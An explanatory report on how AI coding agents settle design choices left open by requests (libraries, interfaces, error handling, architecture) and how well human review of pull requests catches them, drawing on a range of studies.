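# Who makes the design decisions when AI agents write code, and how well people review them

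## What is a coding agent, and at which points can a person decide or check?

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task in plain language, then edits files, runs commands and tests, and submits the result with little or no step-by-step direction. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Software engineers began adopting these tools in large numbers during 2025. Before that, the person who wrote a change to a program also made the many choices that the request left open. Agents now make some of those choices. The evidence conflicts on how large a share they make and on whether the people who approve the code still examine the choices in it.

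Programmers who share a project usually propose code changes in a pull request, which others can examine before the changes join the shared code. On GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code, agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) draws on GitHub's annual report and gives that total for September. GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the true share is at least this high. It also counts pull requests rather than lines, so the share of all code that agents write could be quite different.

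Nesbitt (2026), in *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages*, found a far smaller number by counting only commits (saved steps of work) that declared AI involvement. In the 5,682 projects behind the most heavily used open-source packages, these made up 0.48% of commits in August 2025 and 5.32% in July 2026. This count misses undeclared use. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), a study of agent use in 128,018 GitHub projects, points out that users can switch off the marks that agents leave.

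### How an agent works through a task

The AI coding tools of the early 2020s completed text. A programmer typed part of a line, the tool suggested the rest of it or the next few lines, and the programmer accepted the suggestion or kept typing. Mozannar and colleagues, cited by Robbes and colleagues, found that developers spent 22% of their time evaluating suggestions from GitHub's tool Copilot and 14% writing new code. At Meta, programmers accepted 22% of what the company's own tool suggested. Any suggested code that entered the program had first been shown to someone working on that passage.

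An agent runs the same kind of language model in a loop. A program called the harness sends the model the task. The model answers with text that may contain tool calls, which are structured requests to open a file, change it or run a command. The harness carries out these requests, asking the user's permission first if the action is sensitive and the settings require it. It then adds the results to the record of everything so far and sends the record back to the model. The loop continues until the model's answer marks the task as complete.

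Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a coding agent to let customers download their invoices as PDF files. The agent searches the project for the code that handles orders and reads it. It may write a plan. It then edits and creates files, tries to run the program, reads any error messages and makes corrections. If the project has tests, which are small programs that check whether the software works as it should, the agent runs them and keeps editing until they pass. Then it saves its work with a description and opens a pull request. Anthropic's *how claude code works* divides this work into three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying results.

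Agents mostly work in the background while their users do other things. A run can take a long time because each turn of the loop sends the model a longer record than the last. A developer can approve every action, or can hand over a bug report and come back to a finished pull request, in which case the first code a person sees is the whole change.

### What counts as a design decision

A design decision is a choice among workable alternatives that later code will depend on. The invoice task contains at least four.

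- The agent needs a library, a body of ready-made code by other people, to produce PDF files. Several exist. The shop will rely on the chosen one for updates and security fixes for as long as the feature lives.
- The new code needs an interface, the agreed form in which other parts of the program call on it. It could take an order number and look up the rest, or it could expect the complete order. Every later feature that needs an invoice will have to use the form that the agent picked.
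- Some old orders will lack a billing address. The code could refuse to produce the invoice and report an error, or it could leave the address blank and carry on. This is a choice about error handling, and the shop's bookkeeper may care about it more than any programmer does.
- The web server could create the file while the customer waits, or it could pass the job to a separate component that works through a queue. That is a question of architecture: how to divide the program into parts and how the parts communicate.

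The owner's sentence doesn't specify any of these choices, so the agent has to make all of them to finish, whether deliberately or by habit. A test can catch a bug, such as an invoice that adds the tax twice, but a passing test is little evidence that a design decision was good. For example, a test that checks whether the customer receives a correct PDF will pass with any competent library and with either architecture.

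### Five points where a person can step in

A person can make decisions or check the agent's work when requesting a change, reading the plan, answering permission prompts, reviewing the diff, and merging the change into the shared code.

A person can settle any decision in advance by including it in the request, provided they think of it. Robbes and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks for a feature in a particular module with a particular library. If the developer had asked only for the feature, the agent would have made both choices. Many projects also keep standing rules in an instruction file such as AGENTS.md, which the harness adds to the model's input on every run. But the agent hasn't written any code yet at this point, so the person has to guess which questions will come up.

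A plan, if there is one, raises those questions before the agent writes any code. One plan that Robbes and colleagues found in a public project was 188 lines long and covered the main decisions and the reasons for them, the architecture, the order of the work, the tests and the risks. Someone who reads a plan like this can object to a choice before the agent implements it. Some engineers now put most of their effort into planning. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who runs 20 to 30 agents at once from his own detailed plans and ships about 40 pull requests a day. He has largely stopped reading the code, which an automated check examines before it is merged. Chen works alone, and Osmani warns that a team with many users and an old system should not copy him. The agent may also depart from the plan when it meets an obstacle.

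During the run, the harness may show permission prompts, each asking the user to approve one action. The prompt shows a command or an edit without the rest of the task. For example, a prompt to install a PDF package shows which library the agent chose but not the alternatives, and a busy user has good reason to approve it and move on. Users can also set the harness to accept everything, which removes this decision point. Robbes and colleagues associate that setting with very trusting users and with careful users who have extensive tests and confine the agent to a sandbox (a closed-off environment where it can do little damage).

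Once the agent has opened a pull request, a reviewer normally reads the diff, the line-by-line display of what the pull request adds and removes. The reviewer can comment on single lines, ask for changes or approve. The diff contains the result of every decision, but usually not the alternatives. A new library, for instance, appears as one added line in the list of packages that the project needs. An agent's model often weighs options in its intermediate text, but as Osmani notes, that text is rarely attached to the pull request, and the reviewer has to work out the reasons again. A reviewer who disagrees with the architecture can still send the work back. The agent may need only minutes to redo it, but the reviewer then has a second large diff to read.

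Merging adds the pull request to the shared code. Whoever merges it sees the results of the automated checks and any approvals. An approval is a recorded statement, tied to an account, that the pull request may be merged. Rules about approval vary between organisations. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018), a study of Google, reports that a developer there typically needed one reviewer's approval before a change could go in, while Microsoft's review tool let authors proceed without any. The Chromium browser project required both an approval and a successful automated check. People can still reverse a design decision after the merge, but doing so takes more work as other code comes to depend on it.

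### What code review was for before agents

At three of the five points, a person directs or supervises the agent. Engineers had settled habits for the other two, review and merge, long before coding agents existed.

In 1976 Fagan set out a formal procedure called code inspection, in which a group met and went through a program line by line. Inspections found defects but took a lot of time, and most organisations later moved to a lighter process in which a colleague opens the diff in a review tool when convenient, comments, and approves. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, asked what this lighter review was for. They watched and interviewed 17 people at Microsoft, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject.

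When programmers were asked their top reason for reviewing code, 44% chose finding defects and 39% chose improving code that already worked, such as by making it easier to read. Fewer than one in ten chose spreading knowledge or keeping the team aware of changes, yet all but one of the interviewees brought up learning without being asked about it. They valued review because it left more than one person familiar with each part of the program. At Google, the employee who introduced code review told Sadowski and colleagues that the main purpose was to make developers write code that other developers could understand.

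Reviewers' comments did not match what they said they were looking for. Only 14% of the comments in the Microsoft sample were about defects, while 29% were about improvements. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 were about logic errors, such as a wrong condition, six about high-level issues, five about security and three about error handling. So roughly one comment in a hundred was about a high-level defect, the category closest to a faulty design. This count may miss design comments filed under other categories, and it leaves out anything reviewers checked silently or settled in conversation. Still, several interviewees complained that their colleagues commented on formatting and missed real problems.

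Bacchelli and Bird attributed the gap to reviewers' difficulty in understanding the changes. Reviewers found it hardest to understand why the author had made a change, and 91% of the programmers said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review. Reviewers who knew the files found subtler problems and suggested better approaches. When the diff and its description were not enough, reviewers tried running the code or wrote to the author, and in 20% to 40% of cases they talked to the author in person.

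Sadowski and colleagues analysed about 9 million code changes at Google from January 2014 to July 2016. The median change touched 24 lines and had one reviewer, and the median review took under four hours from start to finish. Earlier studies of other companies had found medians of about 15 to 24 hours. Most changes drew no comment beyond the approval. In a small survey, all 44 respondents called review at Google valuable, though only two reported that the comments on their latest change had found a bug. Interviewees disagreed about whether review was the place to discuss design. Some teams wanted most of the design finished before review began, while others used the review to debate it.

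Later work describes much the same habits. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research as showing short discussions, few reviewers and rapid approvals. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in a sample of public GitHub projects, about 14% of the merged pull requests written by people had received no human review, and that this rate held steady over the period studied.

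A decade ago, code changes at Google were usually approved quickly and without comment, so approving an agent's pull request that way is not in itself evidence that review has declined. But the Google changes were small, a colleague had written each one and could explain it, and the median reviewer had four to read in a week. Osmani thinks reviewers kept up, without anybody having planned for it, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it.

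## How do design decisions pass to the agent?

An agent can end up making a design decision that the developer didn't delegate. As with the shop's invoices, every request leaves some questions open, and the agent has to settle them. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, doesn't regard this as a defect in the request, because a request that settled every question would already be the program. Even someone writing a small function for the volume of a sphere has to decide what it should do with a negative radius.

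### One sentence, six decisions

Suppose the developer of a small membership website types "let users upload a profile picture" and nothing else. That leaves at least six design decisions open. An agent could plausibly settle them like this:

| Open question | What the agent might do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Where do the pictures go? | Save them in a folder on the web server | The project has no account with a storage service, and a folder works immediately |
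| Which library resizes them? | Install a popular image package | The model's training data contained a lot of code that uses it |
| What form does the interface take? | Add a web address for each user's picture that accepts one file | A neighbouring feature works that way |
| What if an upload fails halfway? | Delete the old picture first, then receive the new one | This is short to write and passes the tests |
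| Which component owns the code? | Put it with the user accounts | The agent already had that file open |
| What size and type limits apply? | Accept JPEG and PNG files up to 5 MB | Published examples of upload code often have limits like these |

A programmer in a hurry might make the same choices, but some of them will cause trouble later. If the site expands to a second server, that server won't have the pictures in the first one's folder. A member who loses the connection during an upload ends up with no picture at all. If the owner wants pictures for events too, somebody has to copy the upload code or move it out of the user accounts.

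The developer tries the feature with a photo, and it works. Tests may not reveal the choices either, especially those written by a model. Mitsui built 40 small programming tasks, each with one decision deliberately left open, and had three models write 600 sets of tests for them. In 42.7% of the sets, no test could distinguish between the two readings of the request.

Mitsui then showed a model the request, the tests and the finished code for ten of the tasks, and asked where the code might depart from what the user wanted. The model named the open decision in four of 30 reviews. When Mitsui asked the model to review the request instead, it named the decision all 30 times, but typically in a list of seven points, most of which concerned something else. The tasks were single functions, and open decisions are probably harder to spot in a whole feature that has six of them.

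### Why the agent often doesn't ask

The developer of the membership site could have answered all six questions in a few minutes, and agents can ask such questions. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* describes a tool that lets Claude ask the user clarifying questions, such as which database a new project should use.

But a developer who hands over a task and leaves doesn't want to come back and find that the agent stopped after two minutes to ask about file sizes. At least one harness therefore instructs the model to act by default, to resolve ambiguity using the project's conventions and reasonable defaults, and to ask only when the options involve materially different trade-offs. Claude Code has a setting that lets the agent continue if nobody answers its question within a certain time. Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting* points out that the agent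 keeps waiting by default.

Models also miss questions they should ask. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave four models 419 programming tasks with known gaps and allowed up to five questions per task. With a simple prompt to either ask a question or write the code, GPT-5.5 asked about 15% of the necessary questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did best, asked about 32%. These were short exercises and the models ran at low reasoning effort, so a current agent on a real project may do better. An older method that generates more questions found more of the gaps on average, but about five in six of its questions were unnecessary.

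*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) found that a model given an unclear request often writes programs that do the same thing on every run, so comparing several runs may not alert the user to the problem. One task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. On every attempt, the model returned the largest number of either kind, while the hidden tests required the largest whole number. In one set of exercises, models settled on a single wrong reading in about 10% of the original tasks. The rate rose above 50% in some versions with deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory requests.

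*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how asking the client questions affects an agent's results on larger jobs. Its 100 tasks were based on real commissions from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000, and an AI model played the client. GPT-5.6 Luna produced software that passed all the tests on 6% of the tasks when it could not ask questions, 49% when it could question the client before starting, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the outset.

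The 6% makes silence look worse than it usually is, because the tests expected particular inputs and outputs that an agent could hardly guess.

The gap between 49% and 75% is harder to dismiss. The agent was told to clarify the important details and could ask unlimited questions, but it missed or misunderstood enough to fail many more tasks. In the original conversations with human freelancers, an average of 69% of the requirements that emerged after the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation.

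### Five mechanisms

Gaps in a request are only one way that design decisions pass to an agent. In *Architecture Without Architects*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) surveyed six tools and identified five mechanisms by which agents make architectural decisions that nobody reviews as architecture: model selection, task decomposition, default configuration, scaffolding and integration protocols. They call the result "vibe architecting", after "vibe coding", Karpathy's term for building software by describing it in plain language.

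Model selection matters because different models structure code differently. In the Orchid benchmark, which Mitsui cites, two programs written for the same ambiguous request behaved differently on 28% of inputs when one model wrote both, and on 57% when two different models wrote them. Developers do think about which model to use, but mostly for reasons other than how it structures code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with agents, found that 73% matched the model to the difficulty of the task, while 27% usually kept the tool's default. Only 9% said that cost and usage limits did not affect their use. A developer who switches to a cheaper model for the profile picture may get a different storage arrangement without having thought about storage.

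Task decomposition is the way an agent divides a job, sometimes among several subagents that each write their own files. The program tends to end up divided the same way. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) gives the example of two subagents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird, one making the background and the other the bird. Even if both are given the whole task, they may choose clashing visual styles because neither can see the other's work. On the membership site, one subagent could write an upload form that accepts 10 MB while another writes a server that refuses anything over 5 MB. Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that Yan's company, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had found arrangements of several agents that work in practice, but the agents in them do not write in parallel.

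Default configuration accounts for much of the table above. Konrad and colleagues say that when no instruction file specifies the image library or the size limit, agents fall back on patterns from their training data. Experiments that deliberately leave a choice open can measure which patterns agents use.

With scaffolding, the agent starts a new project from a template or generates the whole project from a single prompt. A developer who types "a todo app with auth" gets a database, a login system and a deployment method without choosing any of them. If the choices come from a template, whoever wrote the template made them without knowing anything about this project. Programmers used templates long before agents existed, but they usually had to pick one themselves.

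Integration protocols determine how a program connects to outside services. Some tools build on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI systems to find and use other software, and the programs they produce use it too. Older tools write each connection directly into the code, which ties the program to the platform that generated it. In both cases, the tool chooses for the team. The choice matters a good deal for a program that uses many outside tools, but very little for a feature such as a profile picture.

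### Three prompts for a chatbot

Konrad and colleagues had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot three times, in separate sessions with default settings, to illustrate how a prompt can shape a program.

| What the prompt asked for | Lines of code | Files | Main parts of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to product questions from a list of frequently asked questions | 141 | 2 | A loader for the list and a chat handler |
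| Structured data about each message, checked against a fixed format | 472 | 4 | A format checker, retries and a fallback |
| Tools to search a knowledge base, look up an account and pass the customer to a person | 827 | 6 | A register of tools, a loop that runs them and a database |

Konrad and colleagues overstate their result when they describe these as three prompts for the same task and conclude that wording alone produced different systems. The second prompt asked for checked data, and the third asked for three tools that the first chatbot didn't have. A chatbot that looks up accounts needs more code than one that reads from a list, whoever writes it, so part of the growth from 141 to 827 lines comes from what the developer requested.

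They acknowledge much of this, noting that the prompts contained architectural expectations to differing degrees and calling the exercise an illustration rather than experimental proof. They also ran each prompt only once, with one agent, so nobody can tell how much the results would have varied between runs of the same prompt.

The agent made some design decisions that the prompts didn't specify. According to Konrad and colleagues' summary of the prompts, none specified a web framework, and all three chatbots used one called Express. The second prompt included a requirement for checked data but not for retries at increasing intervals. The third didn't specify a database, and the agent used SQLite. The line counts don't measure these decisions.

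*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) better isolates the agent's own choices. Canedo gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a full list of features for a task-management service, including the 25 web addresses the service should respond to, but no guidance on architecture. In all three runs, the agent built a working service with every address in place and used a flat structure, in which the code that handles requests shares one store of data. None of the services had an event bus, a channel that separate components use to send each other messages.

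An AI judge gave these programs an average of 5.1 points out of 10, compared with 8.4 for programs the same model built from a description that included the architecture. But two of the four scores measured how well a program followed that architecture, which the agent had never seen when it built the lower-scoring programs. The lower total is therefore weak evidence that the flat structure was a bad choice, and that structure may have been sensible for a small service. The experiment does show that a complete list of features can leave the architecture entirely to the agent.

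### What a prompt makes necessary

Konrad and colleagues use the term "prompt-architecture coupling" for cases where a feature of a prompt forces the surrounding program to contain certain components. The term applies to software that itself uses a language model, such as a chatbot. They describe six couplings and divide them into contingent ones, which may weaken as models improve, and fundamental ones, which will remain however good models become.

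Structured output is one of their contingent couplings. If a program needs the model's answer in a fixed format, and the model sometimes breaks the format, the program needs code to check the answer, ask again and handle repeated failure. Much of that code would be unnecessary if the model always kept to the format.

Tool calling is a fundamental coupling between a model and the code around it, because even a better model would need that code. For example, a model can only request a search for a customer's account. Other code has to receive the request, check it, run the search and return the result.

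Konrad and colleagues based the division on an analysis of existing tools and documentation, and have not tested it. It is still useful for separating decisions from necessities. The chatbot with tools needed something to run the tools, so including it wasn't a design decision, but the agent did decide to limit the loop to ten runs. Likewise, any site that accepts profile pictures has to store them, but where to store them is a decision.

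### How much of this is new?

Konrad and colleagues say that architectural decisions made by agents differ from those made by people in scale, speed and opacity. A single interaction can settle the framework, database, login system and deployment together. An agent takes seconds over choices that a team might discuss for days. The choices are in the generated code, with no record of the reasons for them.

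Opacity is the least new of these, because commits by people also leave out design reasoning. *Lore* (2026), a proposal for recording decisions alongside code, uses the term "Decision Shadow" for everything a commit leaves out, such as rejected alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them.

People may record even fewer of their decisions than agents do. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) compared 204 data analyses by AI agents with 19 by human teams, all of the same question about red cards in football. The written reports included about 64% of the decisions in the agents' code and 53% of those in the humans'. These figures may not apply to pull requests, because a report is part of the job in data analysis and all the agents ran on one model.

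A person who wrote the code can often explain it later, though, and Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers at Microsoft relied on conversations of this kind. An agent can also explain its code on request, but without the record of its run it has to infer the reasons from the code, as a reviewer would. Konrad and colleagues suggest extracting the reasons from the agent's intermediate text and saving them as decision records. If that text is accurate, preserving the reasons for design decisions could be easier with agents than with people.

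Agents' speed mainly changes how much time other people have to respond. A human programmer also picks a file-size limit in seconds, and teams have only ever discussed a few large choices at length. But when a feature took a week to write, colleagues had that week to hear about it and object. Konrad and colleagues point out that an agent can set up a system in minutes, while a team needs hours or days to audit it.

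Human programmers also submitted finished features with many decisions inside. A colleague who built the profile-picture feature by hand would have opened a pull request containing the same six choices, but would have faced most of them one at a time while writing the code. Programmers using autocomplete still faced some choices this way, but *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) points out that an agent adds libraries as part of a larger plan without asking for approval of each one.

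In many companies, people without the title of architect have long made architectural decisions, but somebody on the team usually knew that there had been a choice. When an agent writes the code, possibly nobody knows. The developer of the membership site may learn that the program deletes the old picture before receiving the new one only when a member reports that hers is missing.

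## What do agents choose when the request leaves the choice open?

An agent default is what an agent chooses when neither the request nor the project's instructions specify a choice. For libraries, researchers can repeat a request that doesn't specify one many times and count how often the agent installs each package. Defaults in interfaces, error handling and architecture are harder to label, so most studies of them measure how well the resulting code works.

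### Libraries and services

In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) set up four small new projects: two web applications, a Python service and a command-line tool. They gave Claude Code open requests that named no product, such as "add user authentication". The requests covered 20 categories of tool, with five wordings for each. Three models answered every applicable request three times, and the researchers reset the project after each answer. Other Claude agents then read the 2,430 answers and recorded the main tool picked in each.

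Ong and Vikati published these results in February for their firm, Amplifying. In July, the firm's *What Fable Actually Chooses* reported how two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, answered the same requests. They were much more likely than the earlier models to write a feature themselves instead of adopting an existing tool, a choice Amplifying calls custom code.

| Model | Custom code, all categories | Caching | Monitoring and error tracking | Email |
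|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 0% | 12% | 32% |
| Opus 4.5 | 11.8% | 27% | 24% | 15% |
| Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 33% | 32% | 17% |
| Opus 4.8 | 20.5% | 46% | 35% | 32% |
| Fable 5 | 21.4% | 57% | 42% | 34% |

Caching means keeping a copy of recently used data so the program doesn't have to fetch it again. Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, while Fable 5 did in 16 of 28 answers. But the two models wrote their own email code about equally often.

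Some of the overall rise in custom code may come from how answers were counted. In February, 357 answers contained no clear pick, 136 of them because the agent asked a question instead. Requests for feature flags, switches that turn parts of a program on or off, were among the most likely to end without a pick. Agents mostly build feature flags themselves, so the share of custom code goes up a little when a newer model makes a pick for more of those requests. This can't explain the rise within caching.

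Amplifying attributes the change to the model generation. The training data for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 runs to January 2026, while the data for the three older models stops in August 2025. On 248 requests that both newer models answered, they agreed 95% of the time on whether to build or adopt a tool, and 80% of the time on the exact tool. When the request was for a feature-flag service, for example, Fable 5 picked PostHog all nine times, while Opus 4.8 split its nine picks among three companies. A team that switches to a newer generation may therefore get fewer dependencies (code by others that a program needs to run) without deciding to. But all five models come from one company. Amplifying also collected the older models' answers in February and the newer models' answers in June, so updates to Claude Code could have contributed to the change.

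For example, when asked to "add caching" to the Python service, Sonnet 4.5 proposed Redis, a separate program that holds data in memory and can serve many copies of an application at once. Fable 5 wrote a small cache inside the application, with entries that expire after 30 seconds by default. The reasons given in its summary were that the project had no Redis and ran as a single process. The summary also said that the cache's interface was small enough to swap in Redis once there were several workers.

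For that project, Fable's choice looks better to me than adding Redis by default, because nobody has to install or run anything extra. It stops being better when the service grows to two processes, because each would hold its own copy of the data and a user could get an old answer from one and a new answer from the other. All 16 of Fable's custom caches came with a note naming Redis as the replacement, but the note only helps if someone remembers it when adding the second process.

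In another case, the agent avoided a service because it required signing up. Fable was adding a login system to an application that runs in the browser, and it could have used Supabase, a hosted service for accounts and databases. In its summary, Fable explained that Supabase needs an account and keys "only you can create". It therefore wrote its own login code, structured so that switching to Supabase later would mean replacing a single file. A developer could have opened the account in a few minutes. Amplifying considers a home-made default fine for a cache but worth a second look for a login system.

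The surrounding project influenced the choice more than the wording did. Fable's most common pick differed between projects in 13 of the 20 categories. It chose the hosting company Vercel for every deployment of one web application, but most often chose Docker, a tool for packaging programs, for the Python service. In the February study, the five wordings of a request led to the same tool 76% of the time on average. Some picks hardly varied. Fable chose GitHub Actions for automated builds 55 times out of 55 and Stripe for payments 21 times out of 21. Ong and Vikati warn that they can't tell whether a tool wins because it is good or because it appears often in the training data.

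Amplifying's labels are also imperfect. When it hand-checked 50 answers labeled as custom code, about 80% clearly were. The company sells benchmarking to makers of developer tools, so it benefits commercially if people believe that agents' picks decide which tools succeed. The counts are still useful because Amplifying publishes the result files behind the July report, but they cover new projects without company rules.

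Amplifying has since tested other agents. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, default to OpenAI's own platform when they build an application, so a developer who doesn't specify a host may end up relying on OpenAI for hosting too. Meta's Muse built its test applications on four different sets of tools. In a comparison of the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 5, choices differed when the same questions were asked in English and in Chinese.

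### Interfaces

Agents' interface choices are harder to count than their package choices, because two agents can design the same interface under different names. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore judged interfaces by what other agents could build with them.

An agent first received a list of capabilities for a library, along with two or three examples of its intended use, and had four hours to write it without internet access. The instructions left the interface open. Three less capable models then used the finished library to write programs. There were 15 such libraries to design, in four programming languages, and 242 programs to write. Each program received a score:

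score = (share of tests passed)² × simplicity

Simplicity, which can't exceed 1, compares the program's size and complexity with those of an expert's solution written with an established human-made library. A program that passes every test but is 1.5 times the size of the expert's solution scores 0.67. One that is the same size as the expert's solution but passes only 80% of the tests scores 0.64. The results below are average scores multiplied by 100.

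| Library the programs used | Score | Tests passed | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 86.6% | 64.5 |
| Established human-written library | 46.6 | 85.4% | 61.5 |
| Written by GPT-6 Astra | 45.1 | 85.7% | 58.7 |
| None | 34.4 | 86.4% | 46.3 |
| Written by DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.2 | 84.9% | 42.0 |

Programs passed about the same number of tests whichever of these libraries they used. Those written without any library also passed about as many, but were much longer.

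On 11 of the 15 tasks, the agents reproduced the main ideas of the established library. One task was to write a library for reading command-line options in Rust, where most programmers use a library called clap. Clap supports two styles, a long one that builds up each option step by step and a shorter one that derives the options from a data structure. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both copied the long style. Familiar designs have an advantage, because programmers who know clap can read the copy without learning anything new. But the agents could have copied the shorter style too, so they weren't choosing the best design in any strong sense.

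Models scored lower with DeepSeek's libraries than with no library. Such drops were most common in Haskell, which has far fewer users than Python or JavaScript. Across all the designers, agent-written libraries lowered scores in about 70% of the Haskell cases.

Orlanski and colleagues audited 810 programs that were too long to find out why. They traced 64% to library interfaces that were rigid or awkward to use, and 14% to missing capabilities. Agents tended to implement the functions in the specification and little else. For example, 24 of 33 command-line libraries had no easy way to accept shortened option names, and programs that needed this feature scored 16.7 points lower with those libraries than with the others.

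Telling Astra to sketch example programs first and test its design with subagents raised its score from 44.1 to 46.4, but nearly doubled the cost of designing a library. The harness made a larger difference. Fable 5.1 scored 47.5 in a minimal harness and 39.9 in Claude Code.

These results apply best to familiar kinds of libraries. The training data includes many command-line parsers, but no well-known design exists for how a particular shop's invoice code should connect to its order code. The benchmark also measured how well AI models could use the interfaces, and people may find different interfaces convenient.

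### Error handling

Tests often cover only the case where everything works, so a poor default for handling errors can stay in the program for a long time.

*When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) reports an experiment in which models wrote SQL, the language programs use to read and change a database. The data was supposed to satisfy six rules, such as that no two records share an identifier. When the request didn't state the rules, none of the 60 answers contained any check. When the request stated them, four of 60 answers still had no check, and others enforced the rules incorrectly. For one rule, the average answer grew from 16 words to 153 when the request stated it. Several answers contained unfilled placeholders without a warning, which would have silently corrupted the database.

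The result of 60 out of 60 is less damning than it sounds, because a programmer who needed one short command would probably have left out the checks too. Programmers usually rely on the database to enforce such rules, but the database description in this experiment didn't declare them. The paper recommends declaring them there so that they apply no matter who writes the commands.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, studied what happens when someone later builds on an agent's code. For 1,377 tasks from public benchmarks, they removed the code inside the relevant functions and had an agent rewrite it. This gave them two versions, one by the original developers and one by the agent, that both passed the existing tests. An agent then attempted the same follow-on task on each version.

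The follow-on task succeeded less often on the agent's code than on the human code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gap was 13.1 percentage points, for the model GLM 4.7. In the 454 cases where the two versions led to different outcomes, the task succeeded on the human code 64% of the time. Standard measures of complexity generally didn't explain the difference. It was most clearly associated with changes in how the code validated input and handled errors.

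Suppose the shop's original invoice function stops with an error when an order has no billing address. An agent rewrites the function, and the new version leaves the address blank and continues. The existing tests still pass because none of them includes such an order. Someone later adds a feature that emails the customer whenever that error occurs, but no emails go out because the new version no longer produces the error.

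The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the agents. The human code came from public projects that the models could have seen in training, and the follow-on tasks were written for that code. The models were also from 2025 and early 2026, and each ran only once per task. I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

Projects often have their own rules about errors, such as letting certain functions pass an error up to their caller instead of handling it themselves. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,787 design rules from past code reviews in six projects, had agents fix 495 reported issues, and used a language model to check whether the fixes followed the rules. Agents passed the tests 70% to 76% of the time on the easier set of issues, but their design satisfaction rate across both sets was only 33% to 50%. Giving agents the relevant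 rules lowered the violation rate by at most 6.35 percentage points, and it stayed above 30%. The design figures cover all the rules, not only those on error handling.

One of the issues comes from Django, a widely used framework for building websites, where certain database searches returned duplicates. Developers quickly accepted an early fix that added a single call to remove duplicates and passed every test. They later took it out because it failed with the PostgreSQL database, and the issue stayed open for nearly ten years. Reviewers eventually compared three solutions and chose a different one. When Yu and colleagues gave the issue to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, it used the same call as the early fix and passed all the tests.

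The rules in this study come from reviewers' comments on other people's code, so many human first drafts would presumably break them too. The 33% to 50% figure shows that agents' fixes often need a reviewer who knows the project, but it doesn't show that agents are worse than a programmer who is new to it.

### Architecture

Two of the main studies of software architecture seem to contradict each other. One found that agents do much worse when they have to follow architectural requirements, while the other found no clear increase in architectural problems in projects that adopted agents. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites both.

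In *Constraint Decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) had agents build the same web service many times under increasingly strict requirements. At the lowest level, an agent had to use a particular web framework but could otherwise organise the program freely. Higher levels also required a layered architecture, a specific database and a library for accessing it. Eight combinations of model and harness did well at the lowest level. The share of checks they passed was on average 30 percentage points lower at the highest level. Ghimire and Damian give this figure as 27.

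Requiring a database lowered results the most, by about 19 points for PostgreSQL and 14 for the simpler SQLite, compared with 9 for the layered architecture. Without that requirement, an agent can keep its data in memory and has no database queries to get wrong. Results were also higher with Express and Flask, which leave most things explicit (around 50%), than with Django and FastAPI, which rely more on built-in conventions (around 25%).

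*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) compared 74 public Java projects that had started using agents with 77 similar projects that showed no sign of agent use, from six months before adoption to six months after. A program called Arcan counted architectural smells, which are patterns that tend to make software harder to change. The most common was the cyclic dependency, where two parts of a program depend on each other, directly or indirectly.

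After adoption, the amount of code grew by 12.8% relative to the other projects, but the number of smells rose by only 1.1%, so smells per line of code fell by 6.7%. Larsen and Moghaddam caution against reading this as an improvement, because the old smells were still there, diluted by new code. The 1.1% rise could easily be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%.

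Both findings can be true, mainly because the studies measured different things. Dente and colleagues tested whether the service behaved correctly. Their agents usually produced the required structure but made mistakes inside it. Of 194 failed runs by one model, only 1% failed chiefly because they violated a requirement, while 71% ran but did the wrong thing. Runs that broke a structural rule automatically scored zero, but without that penalty the average score would still have fallen by 28 points. Arcan analyzes only how the parts of a program depend on each other. If an agent puts every file in the right layer but writes a faulty database query, the service will fail its tests without Arcan detecting a problem.

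The two studies also examined code at different stages. Dente and colleagues scored whatever the agent produced, whereas Larsen and Moghaddam measured code already in the project, after developers had a chance to correct or reject it. People wrote some of that code, since a project counted as an adopter if it had an instruction file or a single marked commit.

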